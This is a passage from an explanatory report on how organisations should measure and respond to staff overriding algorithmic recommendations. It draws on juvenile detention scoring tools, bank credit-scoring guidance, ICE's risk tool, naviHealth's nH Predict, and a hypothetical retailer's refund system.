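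These percentages depend on dividing by the right number. Suppose a centre screens 200 young people, 120 of them qualify for release, and staff detain 30 of the 120. The override rate is 30/120, or 25%. Dividing by all 200 would give 15%, which would appear to be within the limit. The Nebraska figures use a different denominator, the 1,191 young people detained. Of these, 578 had scored for release, but the override rate also depends on how many low scorers were released. It would be 50% if that number was also 578, and 10% if it was 5,202.

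Banks sort overrides by direction for the same reason. A *low-side* override gives credit to someone below the cutoff score, and a *high-side* override refuses someone above it. The FDIC measures each as a share of the applicants on that side of the cutoff. It treats a high volume of exceptions as a warning sign, and also a near-total lack of them, which may mean that the bank's policy is too general to limit anything. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), another chapter of the same manual, compares a high volume of overrides to having no cutoff score, but sets no numerical limit.

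The numbers that do circulate in banking have weak sources. In an undated answer to a reader, the trade site BankersOnline reported hearing that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used a 10% guideline that was not in their written procedures. In a forum thread on the same site, *Pricing and UW Exception Management for FL Purpose*, a contributor described a bank that tightened its limits after a six-month trial.

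| Source of the limit | Limit | Does it rest on outcome data? |
|---|---|---|
| National Council on Crime and Delinquency, reported by Steinhart | At most 15% of those who qualify for release | Steinhart cites none for it |
| Casey Foundation advisers, reported by Steinhart | At most 15–20% of the same group | Steinhart cites none for it |
| Steinhart's warning level | Above 25% of the same group | He cites none for it |
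| OCC examiners, according to BankersOnline | 10% | Unknown; the guideline was a rumour |
| One bank, according to *Pricing and UW Exception Management for FL Purpose* | 15% low-side and 10% high-side, later 10% and 5% | Apparently, since the bank first compared its loans with expectations |
| FDIC manual | None | Not applicable |
| Canada's directive | None | Not applicable |

Only the forum anecdote links a limit on overrides to results, and nobody outside that bank can check it. Steinhart's figures are based on years of practical experience, but the programme had few formal studies of how young people behaved after release. Even those studies would be little help in judging overrides, because they leave out the young people whom staff detained.

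A fixed limit also ignores how accurate the tool is. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people and 30 of those recommendations are wrong. Staff who spot every error but obey a 15% cap on overrides must let 15 mistakes stand. If only three recommendations are wrong, staff can correct all three, needlessly detain 12 more people and still meet the cap. A range is therefore useful for deciding when to investigate, but not for deciding individual cases.

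The acceptable range for override rates should be wider when a system is new. Steinhart found that initial override rates above 50% were not unusual, and the FDIC accepts a temporary rise while staff gain confidence in a new system. The retailer could wait six months before choosing a range for its refund office, provided that it uses the time to compare overrides with their results.

Organisations can also meet a limit on overrides on paper, by changing what counts as one. Some detention centres didn't count a young person as detained until several hours had passed, and Steinhart warns against treating an overnight stay in a cell as a release. A centre can add offences to its list of mandatory detentions, so that detentions it used to record as overrides now follow the rules.

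### What bank supervisors now expect

US banks have less official guidance on overrides than they did a year ago. In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring, in which the OCC had told banks to review how overridden decisions turned out. It also withdrew the 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The replacement, issued with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI or agents. The agencies said they planned to ask for comments on banks' use of both.

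*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the consultancy Management Solutions, notes that banks should still choose suitable controls for tools the guidance does not cover. A bank whose AI agent recommends loans must therefore set its own rules for overrides.

Tracking the results of overrides is still sound advice. A rule that the Central Bank of Bahrain dates to April 2008 requires banks to name the staff who approve overrides of a model's ratings and to track the performance of those overrides separately. If a bank lends to 100 people below the model's cutoff and they repay as reliably as those just above it, the lenders' judgement is probably useful. High-side overrides, in which lenders reject applicants above the cutoff, are harder to judge because nobody can see whether those applicants would have repaid.

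### Coaching and suspension

Coaching suits a reviewer when a blind review has confirmed their mistakes. Steinhart recommends training staff in override procedures and addressing attitudes that lead them to resist the tool, and the FDIC notes that records of exceptions can reveal training needs. Neither gives evidence that training improves overrides, and it may only teach people to agree with the system. The retailer should therefore discuss the reviewer's good overrides as well as the bad ones, and afterwards check the reviewer's accuracy on planted cases, not just whether the override rate fell.

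Suspending someone's power to override is a much bigger step. The closest evidence is the car parts retailer's trial, in which a complete ban on overrides would have lost the merchants' gains on new products. A suspension should therefore cover only the type of decision the person has handled badly, and end on a set date or after a successful test.

The suspended reviewer's cases must also go to another person. If the retailer let its refund system decide them, those cases would lose the safeguard of human review. If it kept the reviewer on only to click "accept", the review would be a formality, and a significant decision about someone could count as automated under UK or Californian rules. A suspended reviewer should still be able to raise an alarm about a dangerous action.

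### Correcting or withdrawing the system

Many of the remedies in Steinhart's guide concern the tool or the services around it, not the staff. If the tool leaves out an offence that staff consider serious, they will use overrides to detain people for it. For a middling score, the tool may recommend a home-detention programme that the county hasn't set up yet, and staff then often lock the young person up by default.

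Multnomah County, Oregon, found a fault in its tool by monitoring the tool's effects. The tool added 7 points on a 12-point scale for having "no known community ties". Latino young people were often reluctant to reveal where their undocumented parents lived, so the rule affected them disproportionately. The county cut the factor to 3 points and kept monitoring its effects.

The FDIC manual lists several options for a bank whose scoring model has deteriorated. The bank can change the cutoff, lend only to a narrower group of customers whom it expects to repay more reliably, or buy or build a new model. If the change in customers' behaviour is small and probably temporary, the bank may not need to do anything. The retailer can also stop the refund system from making recommendations on opened software while letting it handle everything else.

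Sometimes it is better to withdraw a system altogether. Suppose a blind review finds that the senior administrator was right to reject 41 of the agent's 50 proposals. If each proposal takes five minutes to review, the administrator spends 250 minutes to get nine usable ones, or about 28 minutes for each usable one. If an engineer could plan the same change in 20 minutes, using the agent wastes the retailer's time even if the administrator catches every error.

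### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

An organisation can also reduce overrides by changing the tool so that it recommends what its staff or their superiors already want. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases continue. In June 2018, Reuters reported that ICE had removed the tool's "release" recommendation in 2017, in line with the Trump administration's stricter detention policy. An ICE spokesman confirmed the removal.

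In 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued over detentions in the New York area. According to ICE figures they obtained, officers there had released about 47% of the people rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% from then until September 2019. The government denied having a policy of refusing release. In March 2020, a federal judge found that the groups were likely to win and ordered ICE's New York office to decide each case individually. The case later settled.

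The figures don't isolate the effect of the tool, because officers were also working under the new policy. But they show how misleading an override rate can be. Suppose the old tool recommended release for everyone rated low-risk, and officers detained 97% of them. Their override rate would be 97%. With a tool that recommends detention for everyone, the same decisions would produce a rate of 3%, even though people's risk hadn't changed and officers were no better at judging it.

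An organisation that changes a system in response to overrides should run the old and new versions on the same cases to see how much of any increase in approvers' agreement with the system comes from the changed recommendations. It also needs separate evidence that the new recommendations lead to better results.

### The one per cent target at naviHealth

naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, reportedly pressed its staff to match an algorithm's predictions. The company managed care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans mainly for older Americans. Its nH Predict tool estimated how long a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction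 and that staff who strayed from it risked discipline.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Nobody can predict that precisely how fast an old person will recover from a broken hip. A target for the average stay would allow more variation in individual cases, but a coordinator who let one patient stay five days longer than predicted would then need others to leave earlier than predicted.

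UnitedHealth replied that it did not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need, and that the company based coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. But a tool can influence decisions without formally making them. If staff lose their jobs for departing from its estimates, they have little real power to override them.

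Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month. They alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if the first figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that 90% of all denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. The judge did not decide whether managers had pressed staff to follow the tool or whether patients lost care as a result.

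In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's stay, but must assess the individual patient and can't end care based on the prediction alone. Insurers undermine that assessment when they set targets that punish staff for departing from the prediction, even if a doctor signs every denial.

### Who should judge the pattern

The person who decides what an override pattern means may have a stake in the answer. A system's owner would rather blame the reviewer than admit the system is faulty. The reviewer's manager may protect the reviewer, or blame them to avoid an argument with the technology team. naviHealth's parent company also had a financial interest, because shorter stays cost its health plans less.

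Banks have long dealt with a similar conflict by separating the people who approve loans from those who check them. In an older manual, the FDIC advises that, where feasible, people outside the approval process and free from its influence should review all significant loans. In joint guidance available from the FDIC (2024), four US agencies call for independent, continuing credit reviews whose results reach the bank's board.

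The 2026 guidance on models puts less weight on independence than the 2011 version. Management Solutions explains that the 2011 version stressed separate reporting lines and suitable incentives, while under the new one, the quality of a check depends on its rigour and not on the organisation chart. This is partly fair, since an independent reviewer who doesn't understand the work is little use. But a rigorous reviewer can still examine the wrong question. For example, an engineer who owns the refund system might carefully measure how often reviewers depart from its advice but never check whether the advice was right.

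In the Maricopa study, Eells helped evaluate a rule used by the probation department she worked for. Her job gave the study access to people who knew the process, but it also gave her a stake in finding that the rule had worked. An outside check on the figures would have made the conclusion more convincing.

A sensible choice for the retailer would be a small panel led by someone who manages neither the refund system nor its reviewers, such as the head of internal audit. The system's owner and the reviewer's manager should supply evidence but not vote. The panel needs the power to order changes to the system as well as action concerning the reviewer, because a panel that could only discipline staff would tend to find staff at fault.

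### How much discretion to leave

The case for limiting discretion is that similar people should get similar decisions. Steinhart gives objectivity and uniformity as reasons for using a scoring tool. In Maricopa, Rodriguez and Eells found no racial or ethnic differences in post-2010 detentions that followed the score, once they had allowed for offence and record. In detentions that overrode it, Black young people were still more likely than white ones to be locked up, and Latino young people were less likely. Staff were therefore treating groups differently when they overrode the score, though the bias didn't run in a single direction.

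However, a tool can be consistent and still be wrong, as Multnomah County's was. The scores also have a weaker scientific basis than their precision suggests, so staff who override them aren't necessarily going against the evidence. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *How Consensus Works* describes its method of designing them as a mixture of prediction science, local policy and "informed guesswork". Steinhart adds that every such tool counts the seriousness of the offence, although research gives little support for using it to predict reoffending.

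No tool can account for every circumstance. Maricopa supervisors described young people who had attacked a parent or guardian and had no safe place to go. Their scores did not reflect this, and a strict cap on overrides would have sent some of them home. The same problem arises when a patient recovers more slowly than nH Predict estimated.

It is better to limit the grounds for overriding than to cap the number of overrides. Someone who knows a relevant fact that the system lacks should be free to act on it, after recording the fact so that others can check it. Someone who only weighs the same facts differently has a weaker case for overriding, because the next reviewer may weigh them differently again. In the refund office, a reviewer who has phoned the customer and learned that the parcel arrived broken should be able to pay the claim immediately, but one who just finds the customer's story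 convincing should get a second opinion from a colleague who hasn't seen the first decision.
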